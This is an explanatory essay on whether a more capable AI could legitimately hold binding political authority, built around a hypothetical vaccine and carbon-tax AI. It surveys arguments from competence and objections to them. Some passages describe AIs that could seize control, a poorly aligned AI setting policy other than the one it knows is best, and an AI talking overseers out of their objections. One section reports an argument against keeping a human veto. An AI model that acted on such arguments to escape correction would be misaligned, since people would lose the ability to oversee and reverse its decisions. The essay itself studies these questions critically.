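# Hard synthocracy: could a superior AI ever hold legitimate authority over people?

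## What it would mean for an AI to have authority

Hard synthocracy is a hypothetical form of government in which an AI system more capable than any human or human institution makes binding public decisions without needing human approval. "Hard" distinguishes it from arrangements in which AI only advises human decision-makers. The word "synthocracy" is rare and has no settled meaning. Philosophers and AI researchers mostly discuss the idea under other names, such as epistocracy, algocracy, AI technocracy and handoff to AI, which do not all mean the same thing.

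In a hypothetical case, an AI system has advised a government for ten years on its vaccine purchases and the level of its carbon tax. Its advice has done better than that of every human committee that worked on the same questions. Ministers have always been free to ignore it, but parliament is now considering a proposal to make the system's decisions binding. The health service would have to buy the vaccines the system chose, and firms would owe the tax at the rate it set, with no minister's approval required.

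If the vote worked, it would change the system's standing towards everyone else but not how good the system is at its job. Much of the difficulty of the subject is in saying what that standing is and where it could come from.

### Power, advice, authority and legitimacy

Power is the ability to make others do what one wants even when they would rather not. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* treats it as entirely a matter of threats and offers. An AI that controlled the country's payment systems could freeze the accounts of any firm that refused to pay the carbon tax. This would give it power over those firms without settling whether they ought to pay. Even justified force may not create a duty to obey. The inhabitants of a territory occupied after a just war may be right to try to escape, even if the occupying army is right to coerce them.

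So far the AI in the example has had a different kind of authority, which philosophers call theoretical authority, or more plainly, expert authority. An expert's judgment gives other people a reason to believe something. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses a doctor's diagnosis as its example. A patient who ignores a good diagnosis may be foolish, but he isn't disobeying anyone.

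Practical authority is the standing to give directives that people have a duty to follow because the authority issued them. N. P. Adams illustrates it in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority* with an employee who is wanted at a meeting. A coworker's request is one reason to go, which a heavy workload may outweigh, but the boss's command settles the matter, at least as far as the job is concerned, however busy the employee is. Philosophers call this duty content-independent because it comes from who gave the order, whatever the order's merits. When a child asks why it must go to bed, a parent can answer "Because I told you to". If a stranger gave the same order for the same good reasons, the child would have no duty to obey.

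A legitimate directive is therefore meant to bind people who disagree with it, so an AI whose decisions bound only the people it had persuaded would still be an adviser. Suppose a cement company's economists correctly conclude that the carbon tax is too high. If whoever set the rate had the authority to set it, the company still owes the full amount. It may publish its analysis and lobby for a change, but it may not pay the rate it thinks is right instead. As Adams points out, authority would be useless if people obeyed only commands whose content they judged to be good. Large groups disagree about what their problems are and how to solve them, and they need a way to act together while they still disagree.

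The duty has limits. A manager can decide what an employee does at work, but an order to do something dangerous or immoral may fall outside the manager's authority. Theorists disagree about how strong the duty is within its limits. Joseph Raz, whose account of when obedience is justified has shaped most later work, holds that a valid directive replaces some of a person's own reasons for and against the act. Others think it only adds a very strong reason to those the person already has. On either view, the cement company must treat the tax rate as more than an opinion about carbon.

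Legitimacy is the moral right to rule. An umpire, a boss or a traffic officer can have practical authority over a small part of life without any right to govern a country. Someone who makes and enforces law for everyone needs more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three claims a state may make. The first is that it is justified in issuing and enforcing its rules. The second is that it can create duties by issuing them, as when a new speed limit obliges drivers to slow down. The third is that it has a right to rule, which includes the first two and comes with corresponding duties for its subjects. A defender of the proposal in parliament could establish the first claim without establishing the others. Enforcing the AI's carbon tax might be right because the alternative was disastrous, even if citizens had no duty to obey the AI itself.

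Outside philosophy, "legitimate" often means something else. The German sociologist Max Weber used it to mean that people believe a ruler has the right to rule, whether because the order is old, because they have faith in the ruler, or because they trust its legality. "Acceptance" is a clearer word for this. If nearly everyone in a poll said that the AI should set the carbon tax, that would be good evidence of acceptance, but it would not settle whether the AI had the right to do so, just as widespread belief that God appointed a king does not settle whether God did. Some theorists do not separate acceptance from the right to rule so sharply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), David Beetham held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs. His view ties the right to rule to what the governed think, but not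 simply to how many of them accept the ruler. Even on this view the two remain distinct, because people can be wrong about whether a ruler meets their own standards.

An AI may also be unable to hold practical authority at all. Himma (2024), in *The Nature of Authority*, argues that only personal and rationally competent beings can issue authoritative directives. Adams's analysis supports the same doubt, because it holds that a command works through the speaker's intention to bind and the hearer's recognition of that intention. If an AI is not a person, or has no intentions of the relevant sort, its outputs would not be commands, however wise. A legislature could avoid part of this problem by enacting that the carbon tax shall be whatever figure the system produces, much as a law can tie pensions to a price index. Pensioners' rights still come from the legislature, not from the index. But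 this makes the legislature the authority and the AI its instrument. The solution works less well the more the AI decides, and hardly at all once no legislature could repeal the arrangement.

### Four degrees of involvement

The proposal to make the system's decisions binding leaves much unspecified, because an AI could hold any of several different positions in a government.

An AI could be an adviser, as it has been for ten years, supplying a judgment while a human being decides. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, provided they were warned about its opacity and limitations. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises the outcome as letting the program inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost also notes that such a rule remains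 workable because judges can still form an independent view of the case.

A delegate with a narrow mandate decides alone, within limits set by someone else. Central banks are a familiar example. Legislators do not approve each change in interest rates, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and eventually replace them. Under this model, parliament would set an emissions goal, perhaps with a minimum and maximum for the emissions tax, and the AI would choose the tax rate.

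A public office gives its holder wider discretion and a place in the constitution. An AI in charge of public health could take up matters nobody had listed in advance, such as quarantine rules for a new disease. Rost's "bounded superintelligent authority" is the most careful specification of such an office. Under Rost's proposal, the constitution confines the system to a stated domain, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty, and leaves everything else to national, regional and local bodies. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role, and must periodically renew it. Governments have already given a few AI systems public titles, but a title without the power to make decisions is not an office in this sense.

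No human institution can overrule a final decision-maker. If the cement company challenged its tax bill, an AI system would rule on the challenge too, and citizens who wanted ministers to take the matter back would need the system's agreement.

By the definition above, hard synthocracy begins with the delegate, because the tax rate it sets already binds people without anyone's approval. Simpler systems bind people too. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), mentions a facial recognition system that Massachusetts used to revoke driving licences. Hard synthocracy differs because its defenders would justify it by claiming that the system decides better than any human could. That justification is the same for a tax rate as for a whole government, though the term may sound too grand for a tax rate. The two cases differ in how much people stand to lose if the justification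 is a bad one, and in whether they can change their minds.

The four degrees describe what an AI may do once it has its position, not how it got there. Rost cites a scheme by Han that sorts AI in government by whether its authority is binding and whether the process is democratic. Han finds the most pressing problems where authority is binding and the process is not democratic. In the example, the AI's authority would at least begin democratically, with Parliament's vote.

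### The child king and the grand vizier

An AI can be only an adviser under a constitution and still decide everything in practice. Engineers and lawyers often describe a person as in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop, terms that come from the debate on military drones. Danaher applies them to tax enforcement. With a human in the loop, software picks people to audit only when an official asks it to. With a human on the loop, it constantly sifts the data and issues recommendations or even summonses, and officials then choose whether to act on them. With the human out of the loop, it does the whole job. Danaher adds that some systems rely on factors too complex for people to understand, and an official may be badly placed to second-guess such a system even when the law requires a signature.

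Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-writer of the scenario AI 2027, has proposed terms for this gap between formal and actual control. His draft *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes two kinds of handoff. In a trust handoff, AI systems could seriously harm or overpower people if they chose to, so people must rely on them not to. In a decision handoff, AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if a human formally approves each one.

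People can hand off trust and decisions to an AI on a small scale. A programmer who lets an AI write most of a codebase, knowing that it could hide security holes he would never find, has handed off some trust. If he also stops thinking about how to organise the files and accepts each suggestion with a keystroke, he has handed off some decisions. Whole societies can do the same. In one branch of AI 2027, the American government's AI systems must obey a human Oversight Committee. They negotiate and carry out a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart, and the committee doesn't object. Whenever it had objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why the members were mistaken, until they agreed and approved.

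Kokotajlo compares the position to that of a child king who trusts his grand vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and can more or less ignore the king's. This gives a test for the vaccine and carbon tax case. If a journalist could predict every government decision on those subjects from the AI's recommendations alone, and learned nothing more by interviewing the minister, a decision handoff would already have happened, perhaps years before parliament voted to write it into law.

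The minister's signature would still matter, though. A vizier governs under the king's seal, and people obey his orders because the king could countermand them and has not. The vizier has all the influence but no right of his own to rule. A decision handoff likewise changes who settles things in practice, but it gives the AI no authority that the minister did not have. It can, however, erode the minister's ability to refuse, through lack of practice or embarrassment at having been wrong so often, until the signature is the only human part of the decision.

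A small decision handoff need not involve much of a trust handoff. An AI that in effect picks a country's vaccines could not overthrow the government with that power alone. Kokotajlo finds it hard to imagine a large decision handoff without a trust handoff, because the AIs would have to make every important decision under controls so good that they could not take over even if they tried. He thinks it more likely that, for a period, AIs could seize control while humans still give the orders. He also sees a reason to withhold decisions from an AI that people have every reason to trust. A charity's board may be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or resist dismissal, but still reject her because she would take the charity somewhere it does not want to go.

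One reader of the draft observed that a country's workers could expropriate its shareholders if they all acted together, yet nobody would say the shareholders had handed their trust to the workers. Kokotajlo liked the analogy and said he was somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms. The objection mainly weakens the idea that a trust handoff is a single event with a date, and he had already said that both trust and decision handoffs are matters of degree. Another reader asked about a president who makes every decision herself, but bases her decisions on briefings written by an AI. That looks like a decision handoff in practice, which suggests that an AI adviser could have more power than its role implies.

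### Neighbouring ideas

The oldest of the neighbouring ideas is rule by those who know best. Estlund (2003), in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, named it epistocracy, from the Greek word for knowledge. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. This is very close to hard synthocracy, but the term "epistocracy" includes the reason for the arrangement, which is the ruler's superior knowledge. A country could have a hard synthocracy that nobody defended on those grounds. It might make an AI's decisions binding because two hostile parties trusted the AI more than they trusted each other, or because using it was cheap.

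Technocracy usually means government led by human experts. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) introduces a chapter in which Bertsou and colleagues compare technocracy with decision-making by AI. Both are meant to produce efficient, evidence-based policy, but AI can make public decisions harder to understand and question, and can make it harder to hold anyone accountable for them. Unlike an AI, a technocrat is also a fellow citizen who is subject to the policies she sets, such as a carbon tax.

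Algocracy covers much more than rule by a superior AI. Danaher uses the term for any system of governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so structure and constrain what people in the system can do. He builds on the sociologist A. Aneesh, for whom prices play this role in a market, laws in a bureaucracy and algorithms in an algocracy. An ordinary welfare office with a scoring program can be algocratic, even though nobody thinks the program is wiser than the staff. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) uses the narrower term "AI-tocracy" for systems in which algorithms replace human judgment and people merely carry out the results, whether or not the algorithms are any good.

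An AI that took over a government by force would be a different case, which Danaher explicitly sets aside. It would have power and might in time gain acceptance. Thomas Hobbes would have granted it authority as well, because he thought people owe obedience to whoever can keep order and protect them, however that ruler came to power. Few philosophers have followed him. For the rest, it is easy to deny that a violent seizure of power gives an AI authority, and harder to decide whether an AI that breaks no law, means well and has a superb record could have it.

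### Two questions about the proposal

The vote in parliament depends on two questions, which the debate should keep separate. The first is whether the system would decide better than the people and institutions it replaced. Its ten years of good advice count in its favour, but that advice covered only two subjects, and a minister could always refuse it. The second is whether deciding better would entitle the system to decide. One opponent of the proposal may doubt that the system will do as well once nobody can refuse its advice. Another may accept the whole record and still vote against the proposal because, as Adams observes, it is often rational to defer to someone who has no standing to demand it.

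## The argument that the most competent decision-maker should rule

A member of parliament who meant to vote for the proposal could defend it in a few words. Some carbon taxes are better than others, the system is better than anyone else at finding them, and whoever is best at finding them should set the rate. People have argued in this way for more than two thousand years, nearly always with human experts in mind. In its general form the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

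1. Political decisions can be better or worse by a standard that does not depend on how anyone made them.
2. Some agent knows that standard better than others do, and acts on it.
3. Whoever knows the standard better and acts on it should have authority over the others.
4. So that agent should rule.

If premise 1 is true, a parliament can follow every rule and still make the wrong decision, just as a jury can convict an innocent defendant after a perfectly fair trial. A fair raffle can't produce the wrong winner, because the winner is simply whoever holds the drawn ticket. The standard for a correct decision need not be a timeless moral law. Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, requires only that it be logically independent of the procedure that actually produced the decision. "What citizens would agree to after ideal discussion" passes this test, because a real parliament may decide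 something else. So does "the lowest tax that meets the country's emissions target".

Premise 2 requires the agent both to have knowledge and to act on it. Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy*, lists some reasons why wise rulers might not act on theirs: special interests put pressure on them, they favour themselves, and they deceive themselves about what is right. He thinks good institutions and good character can often contain these dangers. An AI might fail to act on its knowledge because it is poorly aligned, meaning that it pursues aims or ignores limits in ways people did not intend. For example, it could know which carbon tax was best and still set a different one.

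Premise 3 is the step from expertise to authority. In Estlund's early version of the argument, a person's political knowledge is only a strong moral reason for them to hold power. Other reasons might outweigh it, so this version does not quite establish that the most knowledgeable agent should rule. That conclusion could also mean either that things would go best if the agent ruled, or that the agent has a right to rule and other people have a duty to obey. Defenders of AI rule mostly argue for the first claim and offer much less support for the second.

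### From philosopher-kings to competent voters

Plato argued in the *Republic* that cities would have no rest from their troubles until philosophers ruled them, because only philosophers know what is truly good. He compared a democratic city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned to navigate. His teacher, Socrates, may not have wanted experts to rule. As Estlund reads him, Socrates accepted that wisdom gives people a special claim to power (premise 3) but denied that anyone was wise enough to have that claim (premise 2). This defence against rule by experts fails as soon as anyone or anything is wise enough.

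In 1861 John Stuart Mill proposed a milder arrangement. Most adults would have a vote, and better educated people would have more than one, though never so many that they could outvote everyone else together.

The best-known recent defence of this argument starts from incompetence. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) asks readers to imagine three juries. The first ignores the trial and convicts anyway. The second convicts because its members believe bizarre conspiracy theories. The third is made up of Christians who convict the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that none of these verdicts binds the defendant and that the state may not enforce them, even if the defendant is guilty. Likewise, a doctor who let a witchdoctor choose a drug by reading letters in alphabet soup would wrong the patient, even if the drug turned out to be the right one.

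Brennan derives a competence principle from such cases. Under this principle, it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to seriously alter their prospects, through a decision that is incompetent or morally unreasonable, or that comes from an incompetent or unreasonable body. Governments impose decisions this serious all the time, and voters choose governments. Brennan concludes that citizens have a right to a competent electorate, and that a country may have to exclude its least competent voters, perhaps with an exam.

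Brennan thus avoids premise 3. He claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be, and he leaves open whether anyone should. He concedes that excluding voters may be unjust, because reasonable people will disagree about where competence begins, but he thinks it less unjust than letting everyone vote.

Brennan's competence principle gives a defender of AI rule less support than it seems to, because it only sets a threshold. A minister who knows her subject and makes decisions carefully meets that threshold even if a machine could do better. The defender would have to show that human government is incompetent, not just that an AI would govern better. The principle would also apply to the AI. Brennan holds that a defendant can object to a careless verdict however well the same jury decided its other cases. Similarly, a cement company could object to a careless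 tax decision by an AI, whatever the AI's record over the previous ten years.

### A machine in place of the expert

Many traditional objections to rule by experts concern human traits. Experts have their own interests, and extra votes for graduates would go disproportionately to certain social classes, whose members may share unnoticed prejudices. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, calls these the "technocrats are people, too" arguments. An AI belongs to no social class and has no career to protect. Donahue, who rejects AI rule on other grounds, agrees that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to AI. Similar problems may still arise, because, as Sætra acknowledges, algorithms often reproduce human biases, and the companies that build them have interests too.

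Sætra's own argument has three premises. The first is that a society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and that the first purpose of politics is to find out what those are. The second is that the society should then carry out the policies that are best by those values. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic affairs. He does not try to prove that AI is better, and writes that readers can treat the paper as "null and void" if it never becomes so. He cites the AI Economist, a program that designed taxes that raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulated economy, as a hint of what might be possible.

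To avoid focusing on technical details, he imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give the box goals and constraints, and it gives them policies. In rigorous tests it has significantly outperformed human experts. Nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it reasons. The question is whether the society should use it. The system in the vaccine and carbon tax example is close to being such a box.

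Even if the box works perfectly, Sætra's argument has a gap, because his second premise is about policies rather than rulers. A parliament could carry out the best policies by enacting everything the box recommended, without giving the box any authority. To justify AI rule, the argument also needs the premise that people would often reject good recommendations or act on them too slowly. Sætra's conclusion is also broader than his premises. He claims that AI could be superior in certain areas, but provisionally concludes that it should have the power to discover and enact policy in general.

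### Sætra's five objections

Sætra calls the defence shallow because it is incomplete until someone answers the objections to it. He considers five objections, and for each he assumes that the AI's policies would be better.

People may need politics to flourish, as many readers take Aristotle to have thought. Sætra replies that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that few citizens are politically active today. He expects that politics would become more accessible if people debated only their fundamental values and left the technical work to a machine.

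A related worry is that people will not regard a government as legitimate if they take no part in it. Sætra replies that everyone would be equally free to debate the direction of society and equally excluded from making policy. The subjects of an absolute monarch are equally excluded too, so this cannot be enough. His suggestion that citizens could help design the system is better. In the WeBuildAI project, people helped shape the algorithm behind a service that transports donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought its results were fairer. But the objection, as he words it, is about whether people would accept the government, so even a complete answer would not show that the AI has a right to rule.

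He is less sympathetic to the view that computers should not make decisions that affect human lives and wellbeing. Taken literally, it would rule out brake assistance in cars and software that detects financial fraud. A machine incapable of morality is also incapable of moral corruption, so some people may prefer it to politicians. He thinks the important thing is that some person answers for the result, but he admits that this would be difficult with an AI. Ministers can answer for their officials because they control them, and they would not control the AI in the same way. He suggests making the system's producers legally responsible or setting up a human council to supervise it.

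The remaining objection is that nobody can follow the AI's reasoning. Sætra answers that people can judge it by its results, as politicians already do with economists whose methods they do not understand. Four years earlier, Danaher had rejected this kind of reply, arguing that an existing problem does not excuse a worse version of it. Sætra responds that his system only has to be better than what countries have now. If AI made government more efficient and left the rest of political life as it was, he would count that as an improvement. Few of his critics would disagree, but they doubt that AI would leave the rest unchanged.

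### How much Sætra's conditions give away

Sætra thinks the objections fail only if certain conditions hold. People must set society's fundamental goals democratically. They must also monitor the system for bias and unintended effects, and be able to intervene, reduce its role and manage without it if it breaks down. He mentions machine learning models that ran into trouble during the Covid-19 pandemic because their developers had trained them on normal behaviour. Sætra would be willing to trust the decision box if God had made it. But real systems come from companies, most of them seeking profit, and reflect some of their makers' values even when the makers try to be neutral.

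Under these conditions the AI is a delegate with a wide mandate, because the people who gave it its goals could change them and take back its powers. The arrangement barely qualifies as hard synthocracy, and is a much weaker form of it than government by an AI that sets its own goals or that nobody can remove.

Sætra's proposal also gives AI less authority than the argument from competence would support, because it leaves the goals to people. If knowing best entitles an agent to decide, an AI that understood moral questions better than any electorate should choose the goals as well. Sætra avoids this conclusion by assuming that technocrats are not moral experts. Anyone who thinks an AI could become one needs a different reason to let people choose the goals, such as the value of self-government. That reason may also count against letting an AI set the tax rate. Sætra accepts that technical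 questions are also political, and the question of who should pay for cutting emissions is plainly both.

He has since sounded more cautious. In *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, an episode of the podcast Pondering AI, he said that every democracy contains some technocracy but advised against going "all out". A University of Oslo page about one of his talks presents the paper partly as a challenge: if human involvement in politics matters, democracy may need new and stronger defences.

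### Why not keep a human veto?

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, once people have tested them thoroughly and have strong evidence that they are aligned. Matthew Adelstein wrote the essay under a pseudonym while he was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. He argues that it would be a mistake for people to keep the right to refuse and simply follow an AI's advice because it is so good.

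His case rests on virtue, intellect and speed. Human beings are only moderately virtuous, and they were shaped by evolution, which has no moral aims. Developers can give AIs moral aims from the start, so he sees much less of a limit on how compassionate or scrupulous an AI could be. He thinks today's models are already nicer and more reflective than people. If Anthropic's model Claude were coherent enough to be president, he suspects he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. But good answers in conversation are weak evidence of how a system would behave in office, and he agrees that nobody should hand over power until they are reasonably confident that the friendliness is real.

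As for intellect, he expects the future to bring problems too hard for people, such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting them on competition, or how to stop small groups from threatening whole civilisations. Some may also need an answer faster than any human could give one.

Bentham's Bulldog wants the AI to work out what is morally right as well as how to achieve it, which is more than Sætra asks of it. If there are objective moral truths, he thinks the AI should pursue them. If there are none, it should act on a compromise among the views people would hold after ideal reflection, with each view weighted in proportion to its support, as in a parliament. Some decisions are better than others in either case, so he can hold premise 1 without settling whether morality is objective.

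He guesses that a world run on such a compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of a world that got morality right. If humans stay in charge, he expects that nobody will steer the world by any particular moral view, and he guesses that such a world would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. The argument depends heavily on these guesses, because if the gap really were a hundredfold, almost nothing that people could lose by giving up control would outweigh it.

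He thinks advice would not close the gap because people would ignore the advice that mattered most. They have already corrected the moral errors they did not mind correcting, and they are attached to the ones that remain. He expects that if a superintelligent AI told people that the suffering of wild animals was a great moral problem, most of them would not care much. He also compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. This supplies the step missing from Sætra's argument, a reason to let the AI impose the best policies rather than only make them available.

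The comparison with chess is of limited help because Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, and the rules settle who has won. A veto is useless between such players, but it is worth having when the stronger one may be trying to lose or may have misunderstood what counts as winning, which is what worries people about a powerful AI. As for unwelcome advice, the recommendations that people resist most strongly would include an AI's worst mistakes as well as its best insights, and people might not be able to tell them apart.

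He gives premise 3 much less attention. He finds it plausible that what matters is how good decisions are, rather than who makes them, but does not claim to have settled the question.

### Government as a service

Scott Alexander, in an October 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from more ordinary political ideas. He complains that critics confuse two views. Successionists think AIs should take over from humans, killing them or trampling on their interests. Handoverists put human interests first but think aligned AIs in control might serve those interests well. Alexander finds the handoverist view plausible and considers successionism very bad. Bentham's Bulldog fits neither label neatly. He doesn't want AIs to trample on anyone, but he would have them do what is morally best even where people object, and in a footnote he prefers a "worthy successor" to permanent human rule.

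Alexander favours the liberal view that the state exists to help individuals achieve their own goals. On this view, the state is a service provider that supplies coordination, public order and redistribution, and there is nothing wrong with automating it. Just as cities will use robots to collect rubbish if robots do it more safely and cleanly than people, countries should use robot legislators if they supply order and coordination better than human ones. He suspects that this seems strange only because people still half believe that the state is the highest expression of a nation's life and that one of their own should lead it.

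He therefore judges a government by a modest standard, how well it helps people do what they want. He mostly stipulates premise 2. He asks readers to imagine an AI presidential candidate that cannot lie and is better than its human rivals in every measurable way, and then asks what reason they would have to vote for someone else. Part of his argument, like Brennan's, is that the alternative is worse. He thinks human government is about to become more dangerous, because would-be tyrants fail today when workers and soldiers refuse to cooperate with them, and AI may soon replace both.

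Alexander's comparison with refuse collection takes the place of premise 3, but it supports his conclusion less than he thinks. A refuse company collects what the council tells it to collect, and the council can hire another company. Legislators decide what the service will be and make everyone pay for it, including those who would rather not have it. The comparison therefore supports letting an AI carry out public decisions more than it supports letting an AI make them. Having voters elect the AI, as Alexander imagines, would partly meet this objection, but the AI's authority would then come from the election, and its competence would only be a good reason to vote for it.

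### The price of denying premise 1

One way to reject the argument is to deny that political decisions can be right or wrong. If votes only express what people want, there is no correct answer for an expert or an AI to know. The economist Kenneth Arrow took roughly this position. He rejected the idea of an objective social good that exists apart from individual desires, partly because it could justify government by an elite. Lippert-Rasmussen notes in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) that many democrats have answered the argument in the same way.

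Rejecting premise 1, that some political decisions are better than others, removes one of the main reasons for having a democracy. Estlund asks what would then be good about voting. The usual answer is that voting is fair, but tossing a coin is at least as fair. If no carbon tax were better than any other, parliament could draw the rate out of a hat. Most people would object that the rate might be terrible, and in objecting they would accept premise 1. Brennan adds that coins are harder to manipulate or corrupt than electorates.

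Debate before the vote does not solve the problem. Suppose citizens discuss the tax at length and then choose at random among the rates that still have supporters. Each of these rates has the same chance, so this is at least as fair as a majority vote. A democrat may reply that discussion matters because it lets the better reasons win. But as Estlund points out, if some reasons are better before anyone has voted, there is a standard independent of the procedure after all.

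Denying premise 1 would also leave democrats with little to say against bad government. They could not call a war a mistake once a majority had voted for it, or complain that the AI had set the wrong tax. Even Jürgen Habermas and John Rawls, who avoid the word "true" in politics, do not believe that one principle is as good as another. According to Estlund, Habermas thinks moral claims can be valid in a way that resembles truth, and Rawls prefers to call principles of justice "reasonable". Democrats can also use premise 1 themselves, as Estlund does when he argues that democratic decisions are legitimate partly because democratic procedures tend to produce good ones.

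The dispute in the AI industry has been about the remaining premises, 2 and 3. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, the news site Axios reported in late 2026 that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, denied that he favoured anything of the kind, in a statement that Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes in full. Amodei wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better decisions than democracy. He doubts this claim, and thinks it would not justify autocracy even if it were true. He considers government by AI a bad idea for the same reasons.

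Amodei questions premise 2 when he doubts that autocrats decide better. Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* describes a common version of this doubt, which accepts that expertise could justify authority in principle but denies that politics has experts of the right kind. The political scientist Robert Dahl raised a similar doubt about rule by guardians. Amodei also rejects premise 3, since he would not accept autocracy even if it did decide better. Estlund attacks the same premise by asking any expert who claims power, "who made you boss?"

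## Whether greater capability brings better political judgment

Robert Dahl called rule by those who know best "guardianship", and in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) he treated it as democracy's oldest rival. He said guardians would need knowledge of what is good for the public and of how to bring it about. They would also need virtue, a settled disposition to act on that knowledge even when something else would suit them better. Premise 2 of the argument from competence, that some agent knows best and acts on what it knows, requires the same two qualities.

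An AI could have knowledge without virtue, or the reverse. A poorly aligned system might know the best carbon tax and set a different one, while a perfectly scrupulous one might be wrong about how quickly cement firms can cut their emissions. When AI researchers call one model more capable than another, they nearly always mean that it knows more or can do more, not that it is more virtuous.

Dahl doubted that any group of people had enough of either quality to rule the rest. Rost points out that a superintelligent AI might seem to have the knowledge Dahl thought no human group could have. It therefore matters whether Dahl's objections rest on human limits or on something about government itself.

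### Which of Dahl's doubts are about human beings

Some objections to rule by experts are plainly about human limits. Human experts specialise, for example. Dahl, who wrote about nuclear weapons, thought that no specialism covers a decision as large as how to deter a war. A physicist may know exactly what a warhead does but not how a frightened government behaves. An AI that has learned from the literature of every field has less need to specialise. The fear that power corrupts is also partly about human temptations.

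Dahl's point about trade-offs more plausibly applies to AI as well as to people. Almost every important policy trades some of one good thing for more of another, and often involves a gamble. Suppose the health service can afford only one of two vaccines. Vaccine A is certain to save 1,000 lives. Vaccine B has an even chance of saving 2,200 and an even chance of saving nobody, for an average of 1,100. A system that knew all these figures would still have to decide whether an average gain of 100 lives is worth an even chance of saving nobody. Sensible people disagree about that, and no further fact about the vaccines would settle it.

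Any guardian, human or AI, would face this choice. A guardian might still choose well, since some attitudes to risk may be wiser than others. But a defender of AI rule has to claim that the system is better both at estimating risks and at weighing lives against them, and a good record of estimates is only indirect evidence of better weighing.

Dahl also borrowed from Mill the idea that people's interests are safe only when they can stand up for them. One reason is that rulers tend not to know how their decisions feel to the people they govern. An AI that read every letter of complaint in the country might know more about this than any member of parliament. Another reason is that people need to be able to correct their rulers' mistakes. Dahl was happy to delegate to experts if the people delegating kept the final decision, as a patient lets a surgeon operate but decides whether to have the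 operation. Under guardianship, the people governed no longer have that decision. A ruler who makes one bad mistake that no one can reverse may do worse overall than a mediocre ruler whom people can stop, and the further a guardian's knowledge exceeds everyone else's, the fewer people will be able to notice such a mistake.

### What AI can do, and how anyone knows

AI systems have become far more capable in a short time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this with a "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, its horizon is one hour.

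The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours by November 2026, for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, and estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same work. Anyone who rejects premise 2 because machines are bad at difficult intellectual work is relying on a view of them that is several years out of date.

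But the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. A computer can test whether a program works or verify each line of a proof. Such checks help researchers measure models and also train them, since reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise success in order to reward it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

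METR included some tasks of that kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, and neither is about politics, but judging an argument about values is closer to a legislator's work than fixing a program is. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may be temporary.

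Figures from real work show a similar unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing certain kinds of code. This puts the agents' horizon, the length of task they complete about half the time, at a few hours on this work, compared with METR's 27 hours. The two measurements differ in too many ways to compare exactly, but a shorter horizon on real work fits Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Benchmark makers need to mark the answers, he argues, so their benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and overstate what AI can do with messier work.

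AI is improving so fast that any snapshot of its abilities is unreliable. METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic's data, concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of help from AI. The same doubt applies here, since Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the speed-up might hold only for well-specified tasks.

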